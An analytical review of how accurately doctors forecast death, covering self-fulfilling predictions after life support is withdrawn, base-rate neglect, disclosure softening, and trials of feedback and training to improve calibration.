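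The best evidence on the other side is Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*. Of 383 patients with bleeding in or around the brain, 26 died after life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn. Weimer and colleagues used models built from the patients who received full treatment to estimate how those 26 would have fared with full treatment. The median predicted risk was 35% for dying in hospital, but 98% for being dead or severely disabled after a year.

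Whether these predictions were self-fulfilling therefore depends on what the doctors had forecast. Without the withdrawal, a forecast of death in hospital would often have been wrong, but a forecast of death or severe disability within a year would nearly always have been right. The 98% is an estimate that assumes the fully treated patients resembled the 26 in every way that affected the outcome.

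### Waiting longer after cardiac arrest

Patients whose hearts have stopped and restarted often remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Most of those who die in hospital die after doctors withdraw life support, usually because the doctors expect severe brain damage. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before making that forecast.

Doctors often decide early to limit life-sustaining treatment. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* examines 510 such decisions for patients put on a heart-lung machine during resuscitation. The median decision came on day two, and 59% of the decisions were based on a poor neurological outlook. In a German cohort described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients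 whose prognosis was still uncertain.

Some patients who seem hopeless at that stage wake later. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* found that 12.9% of its cohort woke late, and that doctors could not distinguish these patients in the first 48 hours from those who never woke. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3% of late awakeners had good neurological function after six months.

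Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one centre in Pittsburgh. Of the deaths, 867 followed withdrawal of life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest followed organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

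| Estimated chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts divided | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% of patients | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 10% | 86% | 13% | 1% |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise that, for 64% of the patients, at least one expert estimated a 1% or better chance of recovery. That threshold is low, and the median estimate was below 1%. But the estimates may be too low, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had learned to make prognoses where withdrawing life support hides mistaken predictions of death.

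The timing of withdrawal is more troubling than the estimates. Half of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered at the same centre woke more than 91 hours after theirs.

More direct evidence comes from patients whose life support was not withdrawn early. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. After a year, 43 had died and 25 were severely disabled, but 33 had made a good recovery.

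The study tested standard warning signs, not doctors' overall judgments. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later recovered well had pupils and corneas that did not respond, and 2 of 19 had the worst patterns on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. By the second week, these numbers had fallen to 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. None of the 16 patients with at least two bad signs in the second week recovered well.

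A sample of sixteen patients is too small to rule out a true recovery rate as high as about 20%. But Goetze and colleagues cite two larger cohorts, from South Korea and Italy, in which withdrawal of life support had minimal influence. No patient who recovered in either cohort had any of the recommended pairs of bad signs. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* likewise reports no unexpected late recovery among patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis. Forecasts based on several bad signs in the second week therefore seem to be accurate even without withdrawal. Such forecasts cover fewer than a quarter of the patients who do badly, so doctors must still judge most cases on weaker evidence.

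Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew support early. These patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of the patients who did badly with continued care. A model built from the continued-care patients predicted at least a 90% risk of death or severe disability for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. It predicted only a 20% risk for a 36-year-old. Goetze and colleagues suspect that doctors withdrew support from that patient because of other serious illnesses, but they did not examine the reasons for individual decisions.

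### When a prediction model guides treatment

A statistical model can cause the same problem as Dr Evans did. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only the patients predicted to live longer, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

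Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model's AUROC is 0.60 before the change and 0.71 afterwards, because 20 more patients die in the group with the worse forecast.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. If the treatment harms neither group and the hospital gives it only to the group with the better forecast, the AUROC cannot fall. Patients are worse off if the hospital used to treat everyone and the excluded group would have benefited. If it used to treat no one, the same rule can only help. The AUROC can therefore rise whether the model harms patients or helps them.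 It can also fall because the model helps, since fewer high-risk patients die if doctors use the model to find them and treat them successfully.

Calibration is more revealing, provided somebody checked it before the model affected treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after their treatment changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple case, a model calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has made no difference to outcomes. Either patients received the same treatment as before, or the change didn't affect their survival. This result doesn't rule out that Dr Evans's forecasts helped cause deaths, because they matched the death rate only after he acted on them. Most doctors' forecasts can't be checked beforehand, because they have always influenced treatment.

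Researchers could instead model each patient's risk under a specified treatment, as Weimer and colleagues did for full support. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) that most prediction models are built from data in which some patients had already received the treatment in question. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low because the treatment helped similar patients, not because the patient can do without it. Separating these explanations requires a randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, but doctors seldom record their bedside impressions.

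Hiding a forecast from the treating team keeps it from influencing care. Goetze and colleagues cite earlier cardiac arrest studies that used blinded assessments or kept the test under study out of treatment decisions. In their own study, the treating teams and families knew the test results. Blinding works better for a laboratory result or a model's output than for signs doctors can observe themselves, because a doctor who sees that the pupils don't respond may reach the same forecast without being told.

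Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without a prediction model, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would show whether access to the model's predictions increases or reduces deaths, but nobody can randomise whether a doctor privately expects a patient to die.

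## Why do clinicians err towards optimism, and when towards pessimism?

Doctors who refer patients to hospices usually expect them to live longer than they do, while intensive care doctors often predict more deaths than occur. A tendency towards optimism cannot explain both errors. Some proposed causes affect what doctors believe, and others affect only what they tell patients.

### Telling patients more than the doctor believes

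In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) compared how long doctors thought cancer patients in the Chicago hospice study would live with what they would tell those patients. Each referring doctor first gave the researchers their best estimate of the patient's survival. Twenty questions and about two minutes later, the researchers asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a figure.

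For the 300 patients whose doctors answered both questions, median survival was 26 days. The doctors' median private estimate was 75 days. The median they would have told patients was 90 days, though this covers only the 232 patients whose doctors were willing to give a length of time. Doctors would have passed on their own estimate for 37% of patients, a longer one for 28% and a shorter one for 12%. They would have given the remaining 23% no estimate.

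Most of the optimism was already in the doctors' private estimates. The median private estimate was 2.9 times the median actual survival, while the median estimate for patients was only 1.2 times the private one. Softening the news therefore explains part of the optimism families hear, but it cannot explain the errors in most of the studies described so far, because doctors in those studies gave their forecasts to researchers.

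Some of the differences may have been accidental, since nobody reminded the doctors of their first answer. But forgetting the first answer should make the second one shorter about as often as longer, and 85 were longer and 36 shorter. The conversation was also hypothetical, and doctors may behave differently with a real patient.

Doctors who were less than 50% confident had more than four times the odds of saying they would give patients no estimate rather than their own. Lamont and Christakis cite earlier research that found no relation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy, so this withholding may not protect patients from the worst forecasts.

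### Pressure from patients and colleagues

*Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998) surveyed 1,311 American specialists in adult medicine, of whom 697 replied. Sixty percent found making predictions stressful, 57% thought their training in prognosis inadequate, and 80% believed patients expected too much certainty. Half thought patients might lose confidence in them after a wrong prognosis.

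The doctors also favoured good news. Three quarters sometimes found it helpful to "shade prognoses to the positive", compared with 36% who sometimes shaded them to the negative. While 64% generally reinforced patients' optimism, only 5% generally reinforced their pessimism. Doctors may also fear that a gloomy forecast will do harm. *Prognostication and Bioethics* examines their belief in self-fulfilling prophecies, which would give them a reason to withhold or soften such forecasts.

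Fear of blame could just as easily make doctors pessimistic. 96% of doctors felt obliged to explain themselves when a patient did worse than expected, but only 67% did when a patient did better than expected. A doctor who wanted to avoid having to explain a wrong prediction would therefore do better to predict an early death.

The survey recorded attitudes, not forecasts, so it cannot show that doctors who feel more pressure are privately more optimistic. Christakis and Iwashyna themselves note that doctors in SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, were systematically too pessimistic. Those doctors presumably faced much the same pressures.

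Doctors also mean different things by "terminal". When asked how many weeks a "terminal" patient should have left, the doctors gave an average of 13.5, but their answers ranged from 1 to 75, with peaks at about 8 and 24. A doctor who calls a patient terminal may therefore mean two months when a colleague understands six.

### Attachment to the patient

In the Chicago study, doctors who had known their patients longer made more errors, and each extra year raised the odds of underestimating survival. If attachment made doctors reluctant to foresee a patient's death, one would expect more overestimates.

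The length of the relationship also depends on the illness. A patient whose doctor has known them for ten years has survived that long, and is more likely to have a slow disease than a fast-growing cancer. Clinicians in London were often too pessimistic about people with dementia or frailty. Slow diseases could therefore lead to both long relationships and pessimistic estimates, even if attachment had no effect.

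Attachment to a patient may have more influence on what doctors say. Some doctors told Lamont and Christakis that they would give the patient a longer survival estimate than their own. These doctors had known the patient for a median of 78 weeks, compared with 32 weeks for doctors who would give their honest estimate. But after adjustment for other differences, the odds of giving a longer estimate rose by only about 1% for every ten weeks the doctor had known the patient (confidence interval 0% to 2%).

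A better test is to ask two doctors about the same patient, as Escher and colleagues did in Geneva. For patients who went to intensive care, the ward internists were more optimistic than the intensive care doctors, and more accurate. But the internists had hardly had time to grow attached, since patients had typically been on the ward for three days. They were also far too pessimistic about the patients who stayed on the ward.

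### Judging the patient and neglecting the base rate

Psychologists have proposed that people judge mainly from the details of the case in front of them, and neglect how common the outcome is among similar cases and how well such details predict it. This can produce errors in either direction. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) set out this account in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. It grew out of *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2002), which examined how well experts' probabilities match events outside the laboratory, and whether known biases of intuitive judgment explain the errors.

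Suppose Dr Foster looks for one warning sign, which 80% of dying patients and 20% of survivors have. Its likelihood ratio is 4 when present and ¼ when absent. On a ward where half the patients die, the odds of death are 1 before she checks for the sign, so the risk is 80% with the sign and 20% without it. Foster trained on such a ward and now gives those two figures wherever she works.

| Patients who die | True risk with the sign | True risk without it | Foster's average forecast |
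|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 36% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 64% |

Foster looks pessimistic where few patients die and optimistic where most do, although she judges every patient in the same way. Her AUROC is 0.80 in all three places because it measures only how well she ranks patients by risk, so it does not reveal her miscalibration.

In a setting where 10% of patients die, the clinician overstates the risk of death by 49 percentage points for patients with the sign and by 17 points for the rest. Boeck and colleagues likewise found the largest errors among the intensive care patients whom staff expected to do badly.

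Overestimating how well the sign predicts death causes a different error. If only 60% of dying patients and 40% of survivors had the sign, then on a ward where half the patients die, the true risk of death would be 60% with the sign and 40% without it. Foster's forecasts of 80% and 20% would be too extreme, even though her average forecast would still be right.

Real people ignore the base rate less completely than Foster does. *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which participants learned from experience how often share prices rose in a simulated stock market. They remembered the overall frequency accurately but adjusted their forecasts only partly for it, and not at all for how informative the company figures were. If Foster adjusted halfway (on a logarithmic scale of odds) for a 10% death rate,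 she would give a patient with the sign a 57% risk, still far above the true 31%.

Åstebro and Koehler tested the account on advisers who judged new inventions. The advisers ranked 559 ideas well, but few of the ideas reached the market and the advisers overstated the chance that one would. Because the rare outcome was a good one, their error looked like optimism. Overstating a rare outcome need not come from a gloomy or hopeful temperament.

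### Does the pattern hold for deaths?

Surgery provides a test because few patients die. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a systematic review, compared average forecasts of death with actual death rates in the six studies that allowed it. Surgeons overestimated mortality in five of them. The largest overestimate, about 2.2 times the actual rate, came from forecasts based on written case descriptions.

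*How Accurate is Cardiac Surgeons' Prediction of Operative Mortality Rate* (Oo and Chan, 2023) pooled four studies with 6,795 patients. Surgeons predicted an average mortality of 6.90%, but 4.74% of patients died. Prognostic scores predicted 6.94%, almost the same as the surgeons. The scores' error can't come from absorption in a patient's details, so it needs another explanation, such as surgery having become safer since researchers developed the scores. The surgeons may also have relied on outdated death rates. They also underestimated the risk for high-risk patients, which Foster would not do where deaths are rare.

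Doctors also overestimated mortality in other groups with few early deaths, including the hip fracture patients studied by Karres and colleagues. In *Acute internal medicine physicians’ clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, 9.0% of patients died within 31 days. The doctors' median forecast was 10%, but the calibration plot showed that they overestimated risk on average. A minority of very high forecasts could have pulled the average above the median. In both studies the calibration slope was below 1, so the forecasts were also too extreme.

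Heart failure is a useful comparison with cancer because patients can live with it for years. Researchers who checked doctors' estimates against outcomes found that the doctors overstated risk for both low-risk and high-risk patients, even when they were confident in their estimates. Buchan, Ross and colleagues compared doctors' survival estimates for heart failure outpatients with those from three prognostic models. Heart failure cardiologists gave shorter estimates than family doctors, and both groups gave shorter estimates than the models. The comparison did not include actual survival, so it shows pessimism only if the models were right.

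The difference between cardiologists and family doctors suggests a variation on base-rate neglect. A specialist who treats the sickest patients may know their death rate well and apply it to patients who are less ill. That specialist would be using the wrong base rate rather than ignoring base rates, but either error would make the forecast risk of death too high.

Answers to the surprise question are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Heart Failure* covers 535 patients, of whom 15.3% died within a year. The question's sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 33% imply that cardiologists said death would not surprise them for about 70% of the patients, fewer than one in five of whom died. These answers are not necessarily pessimistic, because a cardiologist who thinks a patient has a 20% risk of dying can truthfully say that the death would be no surprise.

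PiPS2, the British palliative care study, allows a cleaner test because the same doctors forecast the same patients' risk over different periods. On average they overstated the risk of death by a factor of 1.8 at one day and 1.2 at seven days, but hardly at all at 60 days, so overestimation shrank as death became more common. The errors were much smaller than those in Foster's study, so the doctors must have taken account of how few patients die in a day. Rounding could explain some of the remaining error, since a doctor who avoids very small numbers will write 5% for a patient whose risk is 2%.

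Hospice patients usually die within weeks, and doctors usually expect them to live longer than they do, as the account predicts. However, in most of this evidence doctors estimated survival time rather than the probability of death. The samples also leave out long survivors, which makes doctors look more optimistic than they are. PiPS2 collected probabilities, and its doctors showed no optimism on average, even at 60 days, when more than half of the patients had died. The account is therefore better supported for pessimism where death is uncommon than for optimism where it is common.

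The London records offer some support for both halves of the claim, since forecasts of "months" tended to be too long for people with cancer and too short for those with dementia or frailty. This pattern would arise if clinicians judged by how ill each person looked and didn't allow enough for how quickly the disease usually kills.

### Which details clinicians use

If clinicians judge mainly from the case, their forecasts depend on which details they notice. Ferreyro and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with physicians’ predictions of six-month mortality in critically ill patients*, analysed the Philadelphia physicians' six-month forecasts. Physicians were more likely to predict death for patients who were older, had cancer, had a higher APACHE III score (a standard measure of how severe a critical illness is) or were treated in a medical rather than a surgical or other unit. The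 same four factors were associated with whether the forecast was right.

Unlike age, cancer and severity, the type of unit describes a group of patients, so physicians may have taken some account of the different death rates in different units. But patients in medical units may simply have looked sicker. The analysis does not show that physicians gave any of these factors too much weight, because all of them could be good reasons to expect death. Testing this would require comparing each factor's effect on the forecast with its effect on actual deaths.

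In *The simple observational critical care studies*, students, nurses and physicians all predicted death within six months for 41 of 479 intensive care patients. These patients had higher severity scores and lower temperatures, and more of them were receiving drugs to support their circulation.

Researchers can test whether a detail changes the forecast by varying only that detail in a written case. *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* describes patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All had the same organ failure and the same score on APACHE II, an earlier version of the severity scale. The median forecast of death in hospital was 37% for a 50-year-old of normal weight with no other illness. It was 46% if the patient was 70, 44% if the patient had early lung cancer and 42% if the patient was obese. With all three, it was 55%. APACHE II already includes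 points for age, so doctors who raised the risk for an older patient after seeing the score may have counted age twice.

Forecasts differed far more from doctor to doctor than the median did when these details changed. For the healthiest 50-year-old, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from 10% to 69%. None of the doctor characteristics measured in the survey explained the differences. The doctors had all read the same kind of description, so some must have started from a much higher base rate than others, or weighed the same facts very differently.

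### Which causes have the best support?

The best-supported explanation for errors in what clinicians believe is that they give the base rate too little weight or use the wrong one. This explains why doctors can rank patients well and still misjudge their risk, and why they overestimate risk in surgery, heart failure and much of intensive care. It also fits the optimism seen in hospice, though some of that optimism is due to how patients enter hospice studies. A direct test would be to ask the same doctors for probabilities of death in settings where death is rare and in settings where it is common.

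The best-documented reason patients hear more hopeful forecasts than their doctors privately make is that doctors deliberately soften what they say. Social pressure may well contribute to this softening, but surveys don't show that this pressure changes what doctors privately believe. The idea that attachment to patients makes doctors optimistic has the weakest support, because doctors in Chicago who had known their patients longer were more likely to underestimate survival.

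## Do experience, feedback and training improve calibration?

If clinicians misjudge risk because they start from the wrong base rate, they might learn the right one from years of seeing patients die or recover. A fair test of this requires junior and senior doctors to judge the same patients, because senior doctors may otherwise see a different mix of cases.

In their São Paulo intensive care unit, Carneiro and colleagues asked a resident, a fellow, a senior physician and a relative to estimate separately, within the same hour, each of 118 patients' chance of surviving or dying in hospital. Most of the residents had graduated from medical school less than two years earlier, and the senior physicians a median of 12 years earlier. The three groups of doctors ranked the patients about equally well (AUROC 0.80 to 0.82) and seemed well calibrated. The relatives ranked them less well (AUROC 0.63)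 and were poorly calibrated, with many saying the patient was certain to survive.

Relatives did worse when asked about the chance of dying (AUROC 0.56) than about the chance of surviving (0.69). The wording made little difference to how well the doctors did. Even for relatives, the difference could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap and the two questions were about different patients.

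The doctors looked after these patients together, so residents may have picked up the senior physicians' views before the interview. Only five senior physicians took part, and with 45 deaths the study could have missed a modest advantage from experience. But other intensive care studies had similar results. Carneiro and colleagues cite one in which fellows, residents and interns had the same ROC curve, and another with no significant difference between senior and junior doctors. Among the ventilated patients studied by Boeck and colleagues, junior doctors had a slightly higher AUROC than attending physicians.

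In *How do palliative care doctors recognise imminently dying patients?*, White, Harries and colleagues (2018) gave British palliative care doctors written summaries of 20 real patients, which removed the influence of colleagues, and asked for the probability that each patient would die within 72 hours. The 99 doctors who finished had an average Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The scores had no clear relation to a doctor's age, years since qualifying or years in palliative care. Experience therefore appeared to do little for calibration and discrimination combined, which the Brier score reflects. However, 20 patients give only a rough measure of one doctor's skill, which could hide a weak relationship.

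Results for longer forecasts are less consistent. Among the doctors studied in Chicago, the most experienced made the fewest errors, but only after statistical adjustment. Chu and colleagues, citing the 2016 review by White and colleagues, call the evidence on seniority mixed.

Early results from a German study seem to favour experience. In *How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice*, Kupf, Thanner and colleagues (2024) asked doctors in a cancer department in Regensburg about patients' chances of surviving six months after leaving hospital. In the first month, oncologists with at least 13 years' experience in cancer care were right 76% of the time, compared with 61% for residents with a year or less.

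But the two groups judged different mixes of patients. The published counts imply that 80% of the residents' forecasts were for patients who had died by the end of the study, almost four years later, compared with 57% of the oncologists'. The oncologists may have done better simply because more of their patients were clearly going to survive six months.

Specialist knowledge could matter more than seniority. *Comparison of the accuracy and characteristics of the prognostic prediction of survival* (2018) covers 101 patients with terminal cancer referred to a Japanese hospice by other hospitals. The palliative care doctors forecast survival more accurately than the referring hospitals' oncologists, who were more often optimistic. Chu and colleagues report that 22.8% of the oncologists' estimates were within 33% of actual survival and 67.3% were too long. Even a doctor who knew each patient's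 median survival exactly would be within 33% only 23% of the time, so the oncologists' main fault was optimism. However, the palliative care doctors had used a prognostic tool, which may explain their greater accuracy.

Chu and colleagues also describe a Portuguese study of 38 patients. Palliative care doctors predicted survival to within a week for nine patients (23.7%), and junior doctors did so for four (10.5%).

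Medical training probably improves discrimination and calibration, since the doctors in São Paulo did much better than relatives on both. There is little evidence that further years of practice improve either.

### Why practice may not be enough

Doctors can learn from a forecast only if they find out what happened and know what they predicted. They may wait up to six months to learn the outcome of a six-month forecast, and by then the patient may be under another doctor's care. White and colleagues point out that most clinicians don't routinely record their forecasts. They must therefore rely on memory, and people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. If doctors withdraw treatment after forecasting death, they may never discover that the forecast was wrong.

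Weather forecasters have much better conditions for learning than clinicians do. They record a percentage chance of rain, find out the next day whether it rained, and do this hundreds of times a year. Chu and colleagues note that these forecasts are commonly judged by the Brier score. The forecasters' percentages are generally well calibrated, but they also start from computer models and long records of local weather, so feedback may be only part of the reason.

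Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors to estimate the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and checked the answers with chest X-rays. The doctors greatly overestimated it. An X-ray gives an answer quickly, so slow feedback alone can't explain the error. Most people with a cough don't have pneumonia, and doctors who gave too little weight to that fact would overestimate the risk, just as Dr Foster did on wards where few patients died. Missing a case of pneumonia is also usually worse than suspecting it in a patient who doesn't have it, which may push estimates upwards.

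### What a doctor could learn from feedback

Suppose Dr Grant gives a 30% risk of death to patients whose true risk is 15%. He would learn little about his error from outcome feedback (being told whether each patient died), because he already expects seven in ten of these patients to live.

Calibration feedback would combine the outcomes of all the patients to whom Dr Grant gave the same risk of death. If only nine of 60 patients given a 30% risk had died, he could be fairly sure that 30% was too high, because a well-calibrated doctor would see nine or fewer deaths less than 1% of the time. Three deaths among 20 patients would be much weaker evidence, since a well-calibrated doctor would see three or fewer about 11% of the time. Dr Grant might need several years to make 60 forecasts of 30%.

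Cue feedback would show clinicians how much weight they give each sign, such as a patient's breathing pattern, and how much experts or a statistical rule would give it. This could help them distinguish patients who are likely to die from the rest. Calibration feedback could correct their probability estimates without teaching them anything new about the patients.

*A Five-Year Experience With Throat Cultures* (Shank and Powell, 1984) describes the use of outcome feedback at a family practice in Iowa. Before sending a throat swab to the laboratory, doctors had to decide whether streptococcal bacteria had caused the sore throat. They did this for 3,982 swabs over five years and regularly saw how their diagnoses compared with the results.

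Neither the residents nor the experienced doctors who taught them improved consistently. The laboratory found a streptococcal infection in only 31% of cases where doctors suspected one, and in 12% of cases where they didn't. The teaching doctors were wrong less often than the residents when they suspected an infection (58% against 70%), but not when they thought there was none.

The doctors usually got results within a day or so, nearly as fast as weather forecasters do. There are at least two reasons why this feedback may not have helped. The doctors chose between two answers and never stated a probability, so they could not learn how often something they considered 30% likely turned out to be true. The signs of strep throat may also be too weak for anyone to do much better. In the published counts, a doctor's suspicion of infection had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2.

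Doctors seem to have gained more from feedback that explained how to use the signs. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990), 11 experienced doctors in student health services attended a one-hour lecture, had three sessions of computerised cue feedback, and received monthly reports of the percentage of throat swabs that tested positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved.

Poses (1992) followed this with a controlled trial of 14 experienced doctors, reported in *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*. A computer program taught them a rule for predicting the probability of a streptococcal infection, again alongside a lecture and regular reports of how common the infection was. Poses considered the combination promising.

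The regular reports gave the doctors a current base rate, which Dr Foster neglects. But the doctors received the lecture, the computer sessions and the reports together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The two studies, with 11 and 14 participants, are also too small to show how large the benefit was.

No good trial has tested whether feedback improves forecasts of death. Chu and colleagues thought that clinicians should be able to improve through "deliberate practice", in which they review their results and learn from them, but wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet tested this for prognosis. They still recommend that clinicians record their forecasts and check them periodically. Two attempts to teach prognosis in 2018 and 2019, described below, did not test feedback either, because neither gave participants the outcomes of their own forecasts.

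### Learning how experts weigh the signs

In Britain, how to recognise dying became an urgent question after the Liverpool Care Pathway, a plan for care in the last days of life, was withdrawn. Critics had complained that staff were putting patients on it who were not about to die. A 2015 national guideline advised clinicians on what to do when they think a patient is in the last days of life, but not on how to recognise this.

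White and colleagues studied how good forecasters make their predictions. They invited the 19 doctors with the best Brier scores on the 20-patient test to a second study, and 14 agreed. Experts often can't say how they reach a judgment, so rather than asking them to explain their reasoning, the researchers asked for the probability of death within 72 hours in 50 invented cases that differed only in seven signs. They then calculated how much each sign changed the forecasts.

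The most influential factor was the Palliative Performance Scale, which measures how well a patient can move about, eat, stay alert and look after themselves. It runs from 100% for a healthy, independent person to 10% for someone confined to bed who needs full care. Cheyne–Stokes breathing, in which breaths grow deeper, then shallower, then stop for a while, was the second most influential. Urine output made almost no difference.

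These 14 doctors may be slightly less expert than their scores suggest. Their average Brier score was 0.184, but the researchers chose them because of those same scores, so some had probably been lucky and would do worse on another 20 patients. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the invented cases (intraclass correlation 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then tested whether students could learn the experts' approach in a randomised trial, ORaClES, reported in *Online training improves medical students' ability to recognise when a person is dying* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2020). The trial enrolled students in the last two years of their course at five British medical schools. Of the 165 students randomised, 135 finished, 66 of them in the training group.

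All the students first estimated the probability of death within 72 hours for a set of invented patients. The training group then spent a median of under three minutes reading a short online guide to how much weight experts gave each sign. The other students received no training. Both groups then judged 26 more cases, and judged the same 26 again two weeks later.

The main outcome was the average gap between a student's percentage and the experts' average for the same case. After training it was 14.5 percentage points in the trained group and 18.6 in the untrained group. After adjustment for the students' earlier answers, training narrowed the gap by 3.4 points, or about half a standard deviation. (The published confidence interval, −0.11 to −0.34, must be a misprint, because it doesn't include the estimate of −3.43.)

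Trained students could look at the guide again while they answered, and nearly all did, so the early result partly reflects their ability to follow instructions in front of them. Two weeks later, without the guide, the adjusted difference was 1.5 points and no longer clearly different from zero (confidence interval −0.9 to 3.9). The benefit may not have disappeared, since the interval also includes the original 3.4 points.

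The table shows how many percentage points each sign added, on average, to the students' forecasts of the risk of death.

| Sign | Experts | Trained group, before training | Trained group, just after | Trained group, two weeks later | Untrained group, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step down in performance | 6.1 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Cheyne–Stokes breathing | 15.4 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
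| Rapid decline in the past day | 11.5 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Each step of sedation or agitation | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Noisy secretions in the airways | 5.9 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Blue hands or feet | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Less urine | 0.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Just after training, students exaggerated the experts' approach by giving too much weight to performance and breathing and almost ignoring noisy secretions. White and colleagues suspect that some were applying the rules superficially, as students do when they learn how to score well on a multiple-choice exam.

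Two weeks later, the trained students still weighed performance almost exactly as the experts did, while the untrained students gave it much less weight. Yet the trained students' percentages were no longer clearly closer to the experts' than the untrained students' were. The trained students may have remembered less about what percentage to give patients than about which patients were sicker. A student can copy the experts' weights and still state every risk ten points too high.

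Trained students also did better at two weeks on an index of expertise, which compares how much a student's forecasts differ between patients with how much they differ when the same patient appears twice. White and colleagues warn that a student can score well and still be consistently wrong. Students who exaggerate the importance of a few signs could also raise their score, because their forecasts will vary more between patients.

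The trial's greatest limitation is that it taught students to match experts, not to predict death. The patients were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the students' forecasts against. Matching the experts would improve those forecasts if the experts weighed the signs correctly, but the researchers had not compared the experts' weights with how strongly each sign predicts death. A student who learned the experts' weights would also learn any mistakes the experts shared. Poses, by contrast, taught a rule for predicting the infection itself.

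### Starting from the base rate

The Regensburg training was closer to what the evidence on base-rate neglect suggests. Kupf and colleagues gave doctors a booklet of survival statistics for the department's 21 most common cancers. In a lecture, they advised the doctors to start with the figures for similar patients, then adjust for the individual case. The doctors made forecasts for a month before the training, for another month after it, and for a third month after the researchers repeated it. The study covered 18 doctors and 736 patients, and the researchers checked the forecasts against actual deaths.

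| | Before training | After training | After repeat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about six-month survival, all doctors | 72.6% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| Right about six-month survival, residents | 60.7% | 63.2% | 81.1% |
| Right about six-month survival, oncologists | 75.7% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| Estimated survival time within 33% | 23.6% | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Forecasts for patients who later died, all doctors | 62% | 69% | 56% |
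| Forecasts for patients who later died, residents | 80% | 93% | 66% |

Kupf and colleagues conclude that the training improved both residents' and experienced oncologists' forecasts of six-month survival. But accuracy hardly changed after the first round of training, and nearly all the improvement came in the third month. A change in the patients may explain the improvement instead. The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, show that patients in the third month were less ill, especially those whom residents assessed, so more of them were probably easy to classify as likely to survive six months. The training may still have helped somewhat, because accuracy did not fall in the second month even though the patients were sicker.

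The question also changed. Before training, the doctors answered the surprise question, and afterwards they judged whether the patient was more likely than not to be alive in six months. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% risk of dying could truthfully answer "not surprised" to the original question, which Kupf and colleagues would count as wrong if the patient lived. The same doctor would answer "alive" to the new question and be right 70% of the time. The new wording could therefore raise accuracy even if the doctor's judgment stayed the same. The study also had no untrained group to show how much accuracy would have changed without training.

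Estimates of survival time did not improve significantly after training. Kupf and colleagues thought the doctors' survival curves looked less optimistic afterwards. But among patients who had died by the end of the study, the share of estimates that were more than 33% too long rose slightly, from 45% to 48%.

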